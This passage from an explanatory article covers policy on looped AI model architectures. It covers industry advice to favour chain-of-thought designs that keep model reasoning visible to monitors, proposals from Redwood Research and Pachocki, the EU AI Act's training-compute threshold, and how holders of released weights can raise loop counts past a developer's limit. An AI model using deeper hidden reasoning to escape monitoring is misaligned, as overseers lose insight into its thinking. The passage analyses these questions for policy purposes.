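The rules and proposals discussed here do not set a maximum loop count. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report about Astra was true. But this red line was an informal norm with no numerical limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, until other methods can provide similar insight into models. This advice applies only when all else is equal, so a company is free to choose a deeper loop if it performs better.

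Redwood Research asks each company to publish a policy that states which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would set their own limits. Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, but he doesn't propose a depth limit.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold counts only training computation, so raising a finished model's loop count from 2 to 200 during use wouldn't change the figure.

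### Released weights

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer enforce a limit with its own counter, because users can run the model on their own machines and change the loop count in a settings file or a line of code. Compiling the model with exactly four passes doesn't prevent this, since anyone with the weights can compile a version with eight. A licence could forbid higher counts, but the developer couldn't see what users ran on their own computers.

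Companies that host open models could still enforce a limit on their own servers, which would cover users without enough hardware to run a large model. For users who can run the model themselves, the only protection is that extra passes might not improve its results, and they can fine-tune the model so that extra passes do. A developer therefore has to test whether more passes make the model more capable before releasing the weights, and judge the model at the largest number of passes that users could make useful, including by fine-tuning.
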